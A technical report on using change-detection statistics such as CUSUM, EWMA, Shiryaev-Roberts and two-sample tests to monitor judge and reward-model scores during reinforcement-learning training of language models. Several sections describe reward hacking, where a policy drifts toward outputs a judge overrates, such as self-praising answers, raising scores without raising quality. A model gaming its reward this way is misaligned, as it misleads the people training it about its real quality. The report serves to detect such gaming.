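# Concept-drift detection tests for reward and judge score streams

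## Judge scores as a data stream and the three ways they can change

Concept-drift detection methods, from statistics and machine learning, use a sequence of observations to detect changes in the process that produced them. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, trace the oldest of these methods to industrial quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, when Walter Shewhart proposed an alarm for any measurement outside preset limits. Methods derived from his control chart now monitor power grids and sensor networks. They could also be applied to a newer kind of data stream, the scores that one language model gives to another's outputs during training.

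In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output and receives a numerical reward for it, and an update then makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. A short program can compute the reward for mathematics problems with known answers. No such program exists for medical advice or creative writing, so developers use a second model to grade outputs. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model that grades it is called the judge. In this report, "judge" covers both language models that grade against a written list of criteria (a rubric) and learned reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences to output a single number. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises engineers to track the distribution of these scores during training, because the policy's outputs gradually become unlike those the reward model was trained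 on.

### The loop and the score

In each training step, the policy writes several outputs for each prompt in a batch, the judge scores every output, and the training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring outputs more probable. The next outputs come from this changed policy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on competition mathematics with 32 prompts per step and 8 outputs per prompt. Their algorithm subtracted the average of each prompt's eight scores from each of those scores, then made outputs with a positive result more probable. A hundred steps produced 25,600 scores, which a monitor can read one by one or as 100 step averages of 256 scores each.

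These scores violate the assumption of many classical tests that data are independent draws from one distribution. Eight outputs for one hard prompt tend to score low together, and each step's policy depends on all the scores before it. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) therefore treats a language model's interactions as a dependent process. It reduces each interaction to one number and looks for changes in that number's distribution given the past.

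For a single output, write the score as

$$S = Q + E + \varepsilon .$$

$Q$ is the output's quality as careful human labels would measure it. $E$ is judge error, the judge's average score over repeated scorings of that output minus $Q$. $\varepsilon$ is noise, the variation from one scoring to the next, with mean zero. Averaging over the outputs of step $t$ gives $\bar S_t \approx \bar Q_t + \bar E_t$. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same decomposition under other names (gold reward, bias term, noise). The training log contains only $S$. Measuring $Q$ requires paying people to read outputs, and $E$ can't be calculated without $Q$.

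### Three causes of a moving score

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, mean quality is 0.60 and mean judge error is 0.05, so the mean score is 0.65. Some steps later, the mean score has risen to 0.70. At least three changes could explain the rise.

The policy may have improved, with mean quality rising to 0.65 and judge error unchanged. Agnihotri and Kapoor report a real case of this with a judge they froze before training. They measured accuracy against the reference solutions to MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, and it rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent. Training directly on the reference answers reached 76.9 percent. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, within the noise, so the improvement came from the judge's scores. The gap between score and correctness stayed stable over the run. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the judge, and the run lasted only 100 steps, but their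 accuracy figures do not depend on the judge.

The judge may have changed, with a new version scoring every output 0.05 higher although the quality of the outputs is the same. A judge accessed through a commercial API can change this way without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) scored the same roughly 1,500 assistant responses twice, so any difference in scores came from the judge. Replacing one Gemini model with another raised the mean score by 0.022 to 0.072 on four of five criteria and barely changed the fifth, correctness (−0.008). Keeping the model but making the scoring prompt stricter lowered four criteria by 0.043 to 0.152 and raised the verbosity score by 0.025. Some training methods change the judge on purpose. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the reward model between phases of policy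 training, and each retraining can shift the level of the scores.

The mean score may also rise because the policy has moved towards outputs that an unchanged judge overrates. Suppose the judge is accurate on ordinary outputs but scores outputs that contain self-praise 0.5 too high. If the share of these outputs grows from a tenth to a fifth, the mean judge error grows from 0.05 to 0.10, and the mean score rises by 0.05 with no gain in quality. Ackermann and colleagues explain why this tends to happen in training. The reward model learned from the starting policy's outputs, so it becomes inaccurate as updates move the policy away from them. The score then keeps rising while quality, as people judge it, stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues reproduced the pattern by adding known biases, including one towards self-praise, to a judge.

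| What happened | Mean quality | Mean judge error | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Policy improves | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Judge changes | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Policy moves to overrated outputs | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The three causes can also act at once. Let $e$ be the judge error for each output before the change and $e'$ the judge error after it, and let $\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}$ be averages over the outputs of the old and the new policy. Then

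$$\Delta \bar S = \Delta \bar Q + \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e' - e] + \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e]\big).$$

The terms on the right are, in order, improvement, judge change and movement towards overrated outputs. They can cancel each other out. For example, a stricter scoring prompt that lowers scores by 0.05 hides an improvement of 0.05, so a flat stream is weak evidence that nothing happened. The formula assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that on problems the starting policy mostly failed, their judge gave an average probability of 0.28 to answers that were correct 17 percent of the time, so a switch to harder prompts can alter judge error with no fault in the policy or the judge. Engineers choose the prompts and can log them, so a change in the prompt mix is easier to rule out.

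Movement towards overrated outputs is reward hacking when it raises the score while quality stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues express this condition as a rise in expected bias without a rise in expected gold reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with true reward on a base policy's outputs, and hacking as optimization of the proxy that leaves true reward below the base policy's level. Suppose quality climbs from the base policy's 0.60 to 0.70 and then slips to 0.65 while the score rises throughout. Wang and colleagues' condition holds from the peak onwards, but under the *Correlated Proxies* definition no hacking has occurred, since 0.65 is still above 0.60. A monitor needs Wang and colleagues' stricter condition because its purpose is to find the onset, the step after which further training stops helping. The date of the onset always depends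 on the definition in use.

### Concept drift in the streaming literature

Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define a concept as the joint distribution $P(X, Y)$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, and concept drift as any change in that distribution between two times. They classify drift by how it unfolds over time. In abrupt drift, the distribution changes from one stable distribution to another within some short set period, as in a market crash. In gradual drift, it changes only a little within any short window. In recurring drift, an earlier distribution returns, as the seasons do.

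Papers define the types of drift differently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses "gradual" only for a transition in which the old and new distributions coexist and the new one becomes more frequent, and "incremental" for one distribution that evolves continuously. A new judge version causes abrupt drift. When self-praise spreads from a tenth of outputs to a fifth, the drift is gradual in this narrower sense, so Wang and colleagues report an interval of steps alongside each onset step. A prompt schedule that alternates between mathematics and writing would cause recurring drift. Steady learning is closest to incremental drift, which the 2026 framework leaves out of its benchmark.

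Types of drift also differ in what changes. Covariate drift, or virtual drift, is a change in the inputs, $P(X)$, as when a shop's customers grow older. Class drift, or real drift, is a change in the relation between input and label, $P(Y \mid X)$, as when a new tax law changes which taxpayers count as compliant. Webb and colleagues call either form pure when the other distribution stays fixed.

Reward hacking under a frozen judge fits both descriptions, depending on what counts as the input. For example, a judge might pass every good answer and every bad answer that praises itself. At first, 50 percent of answers are good, 45 percent are bad without self-praise, and 5 percent are bad with self-praise. The judge passes 55 percent of answers, and 91 percent of those it passes are good. After more training, 50 percent are still good, but 20 percent are bad without self-praise and 30 percent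 are bad with it. The judge now passes 80 percent of answers, and only 62.5 percent of those it passes are good.

If we treat the output itself as the input, only the frequency of each kind of output has changed. A given answer is as good as it was and gets the same score as before. This is pure covariate drift, which is how Ackermann and colleagues interpret the phenomenon they call overoptimization. If we instead treat the score as the input and quality as the label, the relation between them has changed, because nine in ten passing answers used to be good and now only about six in ten are. These descriptions are compatible. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) quotes the general rule from Johansson and colleagues that a shift confined to the inputs $X$ may not stay confined to them when a function $\phi(X)$ replaces $X$, unless $\phi$ is invertible. A score is not invertible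 because it maps many different outputs to one number.

Honest learning also changes what a score means, but in the opposite direction. If good answers had grown from 50 to 70 percent while both kinds of bad answer shrank in proportion, 96 percent of passes would be good. A change in the relation between score and quality therefore doesn't prove hacking unless we know its direction. The scores alone show only that the pass rate rose, so finding the direction requires labels, as the 2026 framework notes for real drift in general.

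### False alarms, run length and delay

A monitor computes a statistic from the observations so far and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a threshold. An alarm before any change has occurred is a false alarm. The average run length is the expected number of observations until an alarm when no change ever occurs. Halme and Koivunen write it as $\mathbb{E}_\infty[T]$, where $T$ is the alarm time and the subscript $\infty$ means that the change never occurs. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. It varies with the timing of the change, so theorists usually quote the average delay for the least favourable timing.

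If false alarms arrive at a steady rate, a detector with an average run length of 1,000 still raises a false alarm in roughly one in ten runs of 100 steps, with one observation per step. A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the detection delay. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a single simulated path whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. With a threshold of 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change, while a threshold of 1 produced a false alarm at observation 112.

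Theory gives the price on average. For independent observations and long run lengths, the delay of the best possible test grows as

$$\frac{\log(\text{average run length})}{I},$$

where $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution after the change lies from the one before it. For a normal distribution whose mean shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations, $I = \mu^2/2$. Each tenfold increase in the average run length then adds about 18 observations of delay for a shift of half a standard deviation, and about 460 for a shift of a tenth. Rare false alarms are cheap when the change is large. When it is small they can cost more steps than the whole training run contains.

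All of these definitions assume a period in which nothing changes, but a training run has no such period because the policy is supposed to change from the first update. An alarm after a burst of honest learning correctly signals that the scores have changed, but it would be a mistake to read it as a sign of reward hacking. Li describes how similar confusion in deployed products may lead a team to roll back a healthy system or dismiss a real regression as a quirk of the judge. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) make the general point that drifts with quite different causes can look identical in the distribution of the data. In a training loop, the monitored system also causes much of the drift, and Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) observe in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that ordinary detectors cannot separate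 such drift from any other kind. Any test on judge scores should therefore be evaluated by which of the three causes it can detect and which it can tell apart.

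## Accumulating evidence of small shifts with CUSUM and related charts

Shewhart's control chart compares each new measurement with fixed limits and ignores all earlier ones. It works well for large changes, but a small change can last for a hundred steps without pushing any single step's average over the limit, even though a hundred averages shifted in the same direction are strong evidence. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds this evidence up and remains the standard method for small, lasting shifts. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) note in *Quickest Change Detection* that Shewhart and Page wanted procedures that were easy to use and performed well; the proofs of optimality came later.

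### From a likelihood ratio to a running sum

Let $\bar S_t$ be the average judge score at training step $t$, and let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of these step averages in the baseline period. Define $z_t = (\bar S_t - \mu_0)/\sigma$. Assume that the $z_t$ are independent and normal with variance 1, and that their mean is 0 before the change and $\delta$ after it.

The log-likelihood ratio measures how much better the changed distribution $f_1$ explains an observation than the baseline distribution $f_0$ does:

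$$\ell_t = \log\frac{f_1(z_t)}{f_0(z_t)} = \delta z_t - \frac{\delta^2}{2} = \delta\left(z_t - \frac{\delta}{2}\right).$$

If the change happened at step $\nu$, the evidence for it at step $t$ is the sum of $\ell_\nu$ to $\ell_t$. Nobody knows $\nu$, so the statistic takes whichever $\nu$ makes the sum largest, or zero if every such sum is negative:

$$W_t = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{1\le\nu\le t}\sum_{i=\nu}^{t}\ell_i\Big).$$

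At the next step, all of these sums gain the same term. The largest sum therefore stays the largest, and there is no need to store old data. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, derive the recursion $W_t = \max(0, W_{t-1} + \ell_t)$ in this way. Dividing by $\delta$ gives the form that engineers use:

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad C_0 = 0, \qquad k = \delta/2,$$

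with an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. (Textbooks often write $S_t$ for this statistic, but $S$ already stands for the score here.) With $k = 0.5$, the observations 0.3, 1.2, 0.8, −0.4 and 1.9 produce the values 0, 0.7, 1.0, 0.1 and 1.5.

The chart subtracts a constant allowance $k$ at every step. Before a change, the sum falls by $k$ per step on average and keeps returning to zero. After a shift of $\delta$, it climbs by $\delta - k$ per step on average. If the shift is smaller than $k$, the sum still falls on average, and an alarm depends on a chance run of high scores. The derivation explains the usual advice to set $k$ to half the smallest shift worth detecting.

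The threshold $h$ sets how much excess must accumulate before an alarm. Wang and Xie show that the average run length grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay in detecting the assumed shift grows only in proportion to the threshold.

The chart also gives a first estimate of when the change began. This is the $\nu$ that maximizes the sum, which is the step after $C_t$ was last zero. A second chart detects falling scores by replacing $z_t$ with $-z_t$. Running both charts roughly halves the average run length.

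### A worked example in batch-mean units

David Siegmund's 1985 approximation gives the expected number of steps to an alarm for a one-sided chart. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) adopts it for its simplicity and notes that Woodall and Adams also recommended it. Let $\mu$ be the actual shift, $\Delta = \mu - k$ and $h' = h + 1.166$. Then

$$\text{expected steps} \approx \frac{e^{-2\Delta h'} + 2\Delta h' - 1}{2\Delta^2},$$

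or $h'^2$ when $\Delta = 0$. The added 1.166 corrects for the fact that the sum moves in jumps and overshoots its boundaries.

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, $h' = 6.166$. If there is no change, $\Delta = -0.5$ and the average run length before a false alarm is $(476.3 - 6.166 - 1)/0.5 \approx 938$ steps. A one-unit shift makes $\Delta = 0.5$, and the average detection delay is $(0.002 + 6.166 - 1)/0.5 \approx 10.3$ steps. A half-unit shift cancels the allowance, so $\Delta = 0$ and the delay rises to $6.166^2 \approx 38$ steps.

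Halving $k$ to 0.25 makes the chart better suited to half-unit shifts. The threshold must rise to about 8.46 to keep the average run length at 938. The delay for a half-unit shift falls to about 31 steps, and the delay for a one-unit shift grows by less than two steps. The table compares both settings with a Shewhart chart whose limit of 3.07 standard deviations gives the same average run length.

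| Chart | No change | Shift 0.1 | Shift 0.5 | Shift 1 | Shift 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart, limit 3.07 | 938 | 674 | 197 | 52 | 7.0 |
| CUSUM, $k=0.5$, $h=5$ | 938 | 415 | 38 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| CUSUM, $k=0.25$, $h=8.46$ | 938 | 313 | 31 | 11.9 | 5.3 |

The Shewhart chart matches CUSUM's detection speed only at shifts of about three standard deviations. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) describes Siegmund's approximations as fairly accurate for small shifts, so the entries for large shifts are less exact.

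If the step average of the judge scores has a standard deviation of 0.02, then $k = 0.5$ means an allowance of 0.01 per step, and $h = 5$ means a threshold of 0.10 on the accumulated excess. A jump in the mean score from 0.65 to 0.70 is a shift of 2.5 standard deviations, which the chart detects in about three steps. For a jump of 0.002, or a tenth of a standard deviation, the expected delay at either setting is longer than many training runs.

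The baseline must be accurate too. An average over 20 baseline steps has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$ units. If the estimate is 0.22 units too low, every later observation looks too high by that amount, and the average run length of the $k = 0.5$ chart drops from 938 to about 170. If the estimate is 0.22 units too high, false alarms become rare, but detecting a one-unit shift takes 16 steps instead of 10.

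### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

Page judged his chart by its average run length and by its delay in detecting a change at the first observation. The delay for later changes also matters, and *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) explains that no single procedure with a given average run length minimizes it for every possible change time. Gary Lorden therefore proposed a worst-case criterion in 1971. It evaluates each procedure by its expected delay under the least favourable change time and the least favourable data before the change. The best procedure has the smallest worst-case delay among all procedures whose average run length is at least $\gamma$.

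For CUSUM, the least favourable history leaves the sum at zero just before the change, since any positive value is already closer to the alarm threshold. The delays in the table assume the sum starts at zero, so they are worst-case delays in this sense.

Lorden proved that under this criterion the smallest achievable delay follows the $\log\gamma / I$ rule from the previous section as $\gamma$ grows, and that CUSUM achieves it. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, he did this by relating change detection to one-sided hypothesis tests. He showed that if a new test starts at every step, and each has a probability of at most $e^{-b}$ of ever raising a false alarm, then the first false alarm from any of them takes at least $e^{b}$ steps on average. CUSUM is such a family of tests, because it raises an alarm as soon as the evidence from any starting point exceeds $b =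 \delta h$.

This bound is safe but loose. For $\delta = 1$ and $h = 5$, it guarantees an average run length of at least $e^5 \approx 148$, while Siegmund's formula gives 938. Using the bound to guarantee 938 would require $h = \log 938 \approx 6.84$. This would raise the actual average run length to about 6,000 and the delay for a one-unit shift from 10 steps to 14.

In 1986 George Moustakides extended Lorden's result from large $\gamma$ to every $\gamma \ge 1$. If CUSUM's threshold makes its average run length exactly $\gamma$, no procedure with an average run length of at least $\gamma$ has a smaller worst-case delay by Lorden's criterion. Both theorems assume independent observations, exact knowledge of $f_0$ and $f_1$, and a single abrupt, permanent change from $f_0$ to $f_1$.

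A training run violates most of these assumptions. Scores often rise gradually, for example by 0.001 per step, which is 0.05 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 0.02. Ignoring noise, the mean passes the allowance of 0.5 after 10 steps, and the accumulated excess reaches the threshold of 5 about 14 steps later, so the alarm comes near step 24. The chart still works as designed, but the theorems no longer show that it is the fastest possible.

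The size of the shift is also unknown in advance. Wang and Xie review several remedies. One is to run several CUSUM charts with different values of $k$. Another, the adaptive CUSUM, estimates the shift from earlier observations and inserts the estimate into the next log-likelihood ratio. The generalized likelihood ratio test searches over all shift sizes as well as all change times. For a normal mean its statistic is

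$$\max_{1\le\nu\le t}\ \frac{\big(\sum_{i=\nu}^{t} z_i\big)^2}{2(t-\nu+1)}.$$

As written, it responds to shifts in both directions. The computation it needs grows with the length of the stream, which matters for sensor data with millions of readings. A training run has only a few hundred or a few thousand step averages, and a laptop can search all of them at every step. There is therefore little reason to use the simpler recursion here, unless the engineer already knows what size of shift to expect.

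### Charts with another baseline, memory or prior

CUSUM needs a baseline mean before it can start. The Page-Hinkley test replaces it with the running average of all scores so far. Let $\hat\mu_i$ be the average of the first $i$ step averages, and let

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left(\bar S_i - \hat\mu_i - a\right), \qquad m_0 = 0.$$

The test raises an alarm when $m_t - \min_{0\le i\le t} m_i$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Subtracting the running minimum has the same effect as resetting a sum to zero, so $a$ corresponds to $k$ and $\lambda$ to $h$, both in score units. The test is convenient when no separate baseline data exist and the mean should stay constant until something goes wrong, as when the judge repeatedly scores a fixed set of outputs.

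On a policy's own scores, the running average absorbs part of the drift the test should detect. If scores rise by 0.05 units per step from the beginning, the running average rises half as fast. With settings equivalent to $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the alarm comes near step 40 instead of step 24. If scores instead jump by one unit after 20 stable steps, the running average absorbs a third of the shift within 10 steps.

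An exponentially weighted moving average chart, or EWMA chart, gives recent observations more weight than old ones:

$$E_t = r z_t + (1-r)E_{t-1}, \qquad E_0 = 0.$$

After many steps the standard deviation of $E_t$ is $\sqrt{r/(2-r)}$, and the alarm limit is a multiple of it. With $r = 1$ this is a Shewhart chart. With $r = 0.1$ the standard deviation is 0.23, and the weight on an observation halves about every seven steps. With a well-chosen $r$, the chart detects small shifts roughly as fast as CUSUM. Its advantage is that $E_t$ also estimates the current score level, so people can read the plot directly. Its disadvantage is inertia. If $E_t$ is well below zero when the mean rises, it must first climb back, whereas the CUSUM statistic never falls below zero. Wang and Xie describe an adaptive CUSUM by Sparks (2000) that uses an exponentially weighted average as its running estimate of the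 shifted mean.

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure changes how evidence about different change times is combined. CUSUM uses only the most likely change time, while this procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all of them:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1})\,e^{\ell_t}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

With no change, $R_t$ grows by exactly 1 per step on average, so an alarm threshold of $A$ guarantees an average run length of at least $A$. Moshe Pollak proposed a less pessimistic criterion than Lorden's. His criterion averages over the data before the change instead of taking the worst case. Tartakovsky and colleagues report that under this criterion the procedure's delay stays within a constant of the best possible, however long the required run length.

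In the 2009 numerical comparison, CUSUM had the shorter worst-case delay in detecting a shift in a normal mean. Shiryaev-Roberts was faster when the change came long after monitoring began and the engineer restarted the procedure after every false alarm. Those conditions match a judge that scores a deployed product for months. A training run of a few hundred steps is closer to the worst-case setting, which favours CUSUM.

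Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian rule goes further and assigns a prior probability to each change time. In the standard version, the change occurs at each step with probability $\rho$ if it has not occurred yet. Let $p_t$ be the probability, given the scores so far, that the change has already happened. The update has two parts:

$$\tilde p = p_t + (1-p_t)\rho, \qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p\, e^{\ell_{t+1}}}{\tilde p\, e^{\ell_{t+1}} + 1 - \tilde p}.$$

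For example, let $\rho = 0.01$ and $\delta = 1$. From $p_0 = 0$, an observation of 1.5 raises the probability to 0.027, and an observation of 2 then raises it to 0.145. The rule raises an alarm when $p_t$ reaches a threshold, and a threshold of $1-\alpha$ keeps the probability of an alarm before the change below $\alpha$. Shiryaev proved that a rule of this form has the smallest average delay for a given false-alarm probability if the observations are independent and the prior and both distributions are correct. As $\rho$ approaches zero, a rescaled version of the statistic becomes the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic.

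Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a one-unit shift with $\rho = 0.01$. The average detection delay was 8.9 steps when the false-alarm probability was 5.9 percent, and 13.9 steps when it was 0.56 percent. They also simulated a single path with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, and the probability that a change had occurred took about 500 steps to reach 0.8.

The rule is attractive when earlier runs of the same training recipe show roughly when hacking starts, but risky otherwise, especially for small shifts. Each step adds about $|\log(1-\rho)|$ of evidence from the prior and $\delta^2/2$ from the scores. With $\rho = 0.01$ and a shift of $\delta = 0.1$, these are 0.010 and 0.005, so elapsed time contributes twice as much evidence as the scores. A constant $\rho$ also describes training poorly if hacking becomes more likely as the policy moves away from its starting point. A prior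 that rises over the run would fit better, but the simple update would then need a different $\rho$ at each step.

### Dependent and changing scores

All the run lengths above assume independent step averages with a known standard deviation. The easiest mistake is to calculate that standard deviation as if every score in the batch were independent. If a batch has 32 prompts with 8 outputs each, and two scores for the same prompt have correlation $\rho_p$, the variance of the batch mean is $1 + 7\rho_p$ times its value for 256 independent scores. With $\rho_p = 0.5$, the variance is 4.5 times as large and the standard deviation 2.1 times. If an engineer sets $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ using the standard deviation for independent scores, the chart actually has $k = 0.24$ and $h = 2.4$, and its average run length is 23 steps instead of 938. Estimating $\sigma$ from the step averages avoids this error.

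Correlation between steps causes a similar problem, and the standard deviation of the step averages does not reveal it. If consecutive step averages have a correlation of $\varphi$ that decays geometrically with lag, the variance of a long sum grows by a factor of $(1+\varphi)/(1-\varphi)$, which is 3 for $\varphi = 0.5$. Adjusting Siegmund's formula for a factor of 3 lowers the average run length from 938 to roughly 40.

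One remedy is to predict each step average from the previous one and apply CUSUM to the prediction errors, which are independent if the prediction model is correct. This restores the false-alarm rate but not the detection speed. For $\varphi = 0.5$, a one-unit shift in the scores becomes a shift of 0.58 standard deviations in the errors. With the average run length still at 938, the detection delay grows from 10 steps to about 25, because correlated observations contain less information about the mean.

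Tze Leung Lai gave the general theory in 1998. As Tartakovsky and colleagues describe it, he replaced the densities in the log-likelihood ratio with densities conditional on all earlier observations. CUSUM is then still optimal for long run lengths under Lorden's criterion, provided that the average log-likelihood ratio after the change converges to a positive constant and some technical conditions hold. The theory assumes that the engineer knows these conditional distributions, but nobody knows them for a policy in training. The simple recursion also generally fails, so Lai searched for the change time only within a recent window.

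Lai also proposed controlling the probability of a false alarm within any stretch of $m$ steps, instead of the average run length. This suits a training run of known length. For his windowed chart, a threshold of $\log(2m/\alpha)$ on the log-likelihood scale keeps that probability below $\alpha$. With $m = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is 8.3. For independent scores and $\delta = 1$, Siegmund's formula suggests that ordinary CUSUM needs only $h \approx 5.7$ for the same 5 percent limit.

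The score distribution may also change between steps without any fault in the policy or the judge. When a judge only passes or fails outputs, the standard deviation of a single score is 0.5 at a pass rate of 50 percent and 0.3 at 90 percent, so a fixed $\sigma$ becomes wrong as the policy improves. A batch of hard prompts lowers the mean for one step. If the same prompts recur, subtracting each prompt's baseline score removes much of this variation.

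### Greenberg and Mannor's test for falling rewards

A test can also make use of correlation and uneven noise in rewards by giving more weight to the least noisy ones. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2021) describes a test based on this idea for simulated control tasks. Each task consists of episodes of $T$ time steps, with a reward at each step. Rewards within an episode depend on one another, and their variance changes over the episode. But whole episodes are independent of one another and identically distributed as long as neither the policy nor its environment changes.

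From a reference set of recorded episodes, Greenberg and Mannor estimate the mean reward at each time step and the $T \times T$ covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$. For a complete episode with reward vector $X$, their uniform degradation test computes

$$s = \mathbf{1}^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} X$$

and declares a deterioration when $s$ falls below a threshold. Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, so $s$ is a weighted sum of rewards. If the rewards are jointly normal and all of them fall by the same amount, no other test with the same false-alarm probability detects the fall more often.

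For example, suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and both means fall by $\epsilon$. The plain sum falls by $2\epsilon$ and has a standard deviation of about 10, so it falls by about $0.2\epsilon$ standard deviations. The weights in $s$ are 1 and 0.01, so the weighted sum falls by $1.01\epsilon$ and has a standard deviation of 1.005. This fall is about five times as large relative to the noise.

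Real deteriorations may affect only part of an episode. For these cases, Greenberg and Mannor use a partial degradation test, which multiplies the deviations from the reference mean by $\Sigma_0^{-1}$ and sums only the lowest 90 percent of the results. Their mixed test runs this test in parallel with standard tests.

The alarm threshold comes from a bootstrap, which draws whole episodes at random from the reference set and joins them into an artificial history with no deterioration. The procedure runs every planned test at every planned time on this history and records the smallest p-value. After many repetitions, the threshold is set at the value that only 5 percent of these minima fall below. A monitored run with no change then has about a 5 percent chance of any false alarm, however many overlapping tests it includes. Resampling whole episodes preserves the correlations within them and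 requires no assumption of normality.

The experiments used three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, making a two-dimensional cheetah run and making a humanoid walk. Greenberg and Mannor trained a policy for each task, froze it and recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 reference episodes. They then changed the environment, for example by penalizing movement more heavily or making gravity stronger. Each scenario had 100 test runs of 30 or 50 episodes. The tests used both a short lookback window (3 or 5 episodes) and a long one (30 or 50).

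False alarms stayed close to 5 percent for all tests. The new tests detected every increase in movement cost in all three tasks, usually within a few episodes. An episode has 200 time steps for the pendulum and the humanoid and 1,000 for the cheetah. In the cheetah task, the short window quickly detected a 30 percent rise in movement cost, but detecting a 10 percent rise required the long window. A test on the plain mean missed the deterioration in the pendulum task even when the movement cost tripled.

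CUSUM also did poorly in these scenarios, but this is only weak evidence about how it would perform on step averages. Greenberg and Mannor applied it with $k = 0.5$ to rewards within episodes, after dividing each reward by the standard deviation for its time step. This scaling corrects for unequal variances but not for correlations, which lasted hundreds of time steps in the cheetah task. An engineer could instead calculate the weighted sum for each episode and apply CUSUM to those sums.

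The weighting can also give misleading results. In the pendulum task, the variance at some time steps was up to 100,000 times that at others, so a few low-variance steps dominated the sum. When Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pole, most rewards fell but the heavily weighted ones rose slightly, and the uniform test failed. With a shorter pole, the tests raised alarms although the average reward had increased. Only the mixed test gave reasonable results in every scenario.

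For judge scores, a training step on a fixed set of prompts could replace an episode, with one score per prompt instead of one reward per time step. The covariance matrix would then give less weight to prompts with erratic scores. But estimating the matrix requires a lot of data. In the cheetah task, after averaging the rewards into 40 values per episode, Greenberg and Mannor found that 300 reference episodes were enough for a reliable false-alarm rate, while 100 left some weights noisy.

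The larger obstacle is that their policy no longer changes after training. The bootstrap assumes the reference episodes are independent draws from the distribution that will continue if nothing goes wrong. A frozen checkpoint satisfies this assumption, so the method could monitor judge scores for a deployed model. During training, steps resampled from early in the run show how an old policy's scores vary, not how the current policy's scores would look without hacking. The test is also designed to detect falling rewards, so an engineer would have to reverse its sign to detect reward hacking.

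## Comparing recent scores with earlier ones: window detectors and two-sample tests

CUSUM and related tests detect shifts in the mean, but judge scores can also spread out, split into two clusters or pile up at the top of the scale while their average barely moves. Window detectors and two-sample tests compare an earlier stretch of the stream with a recent one. The more general ones can detect any difference between the two distributions, and the engineer doesn't have to specify the size of the change in advance.

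### Two detectors for streaming classifiers

Machine-learning researchers designed many drift detectors for classifiers that learn from a stream and find out after each prediction whether it was right. A well-known example is the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After $i$ examples, let $p_i$ be the share that the classifier got wrong and $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$ its standard error. While the data stay the same, $p_i$ should fall or level off. DDM remembers the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the moment when $p_i + s_i$ was lowest. It then applies two limits:

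$$\text{warning: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}, \qquad \text{drift: } p_i + s_i \ge p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}.$$

When the error rate reaches the drift limit, DDM replaces the classifier with a new one trained only on the examples since the warning. If the error rate instead falls after the warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose the error rate is 20 percent after 400 examples, so $s_{\min} = 0.02$ and the warning and drift limits are 0.24 and 0.26. The error rate on new examples then doubles to 40 percent. Ignoring noise, the warning comes about 45 examples later and the drift alarm after about 100. If the same change happens after 4,000 examples, the drift alarm takes about 270 examples, because $p_i$ is the error rate over all examples since the start.

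Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets with known change points. On one of them, retraining after alarms cut a neural network's final error rate from 35.1 to 0.2 percent. On the dataset with gradual drift, the same network's error rate fell only from 23.3 to 22.5 percent. DDM raised no alarm on census data collected at a single point in time. These results measure the accuracy of the retrained classifiers and provide little evidence about how often limits of 2 and 3 standard errors produce false alarms.

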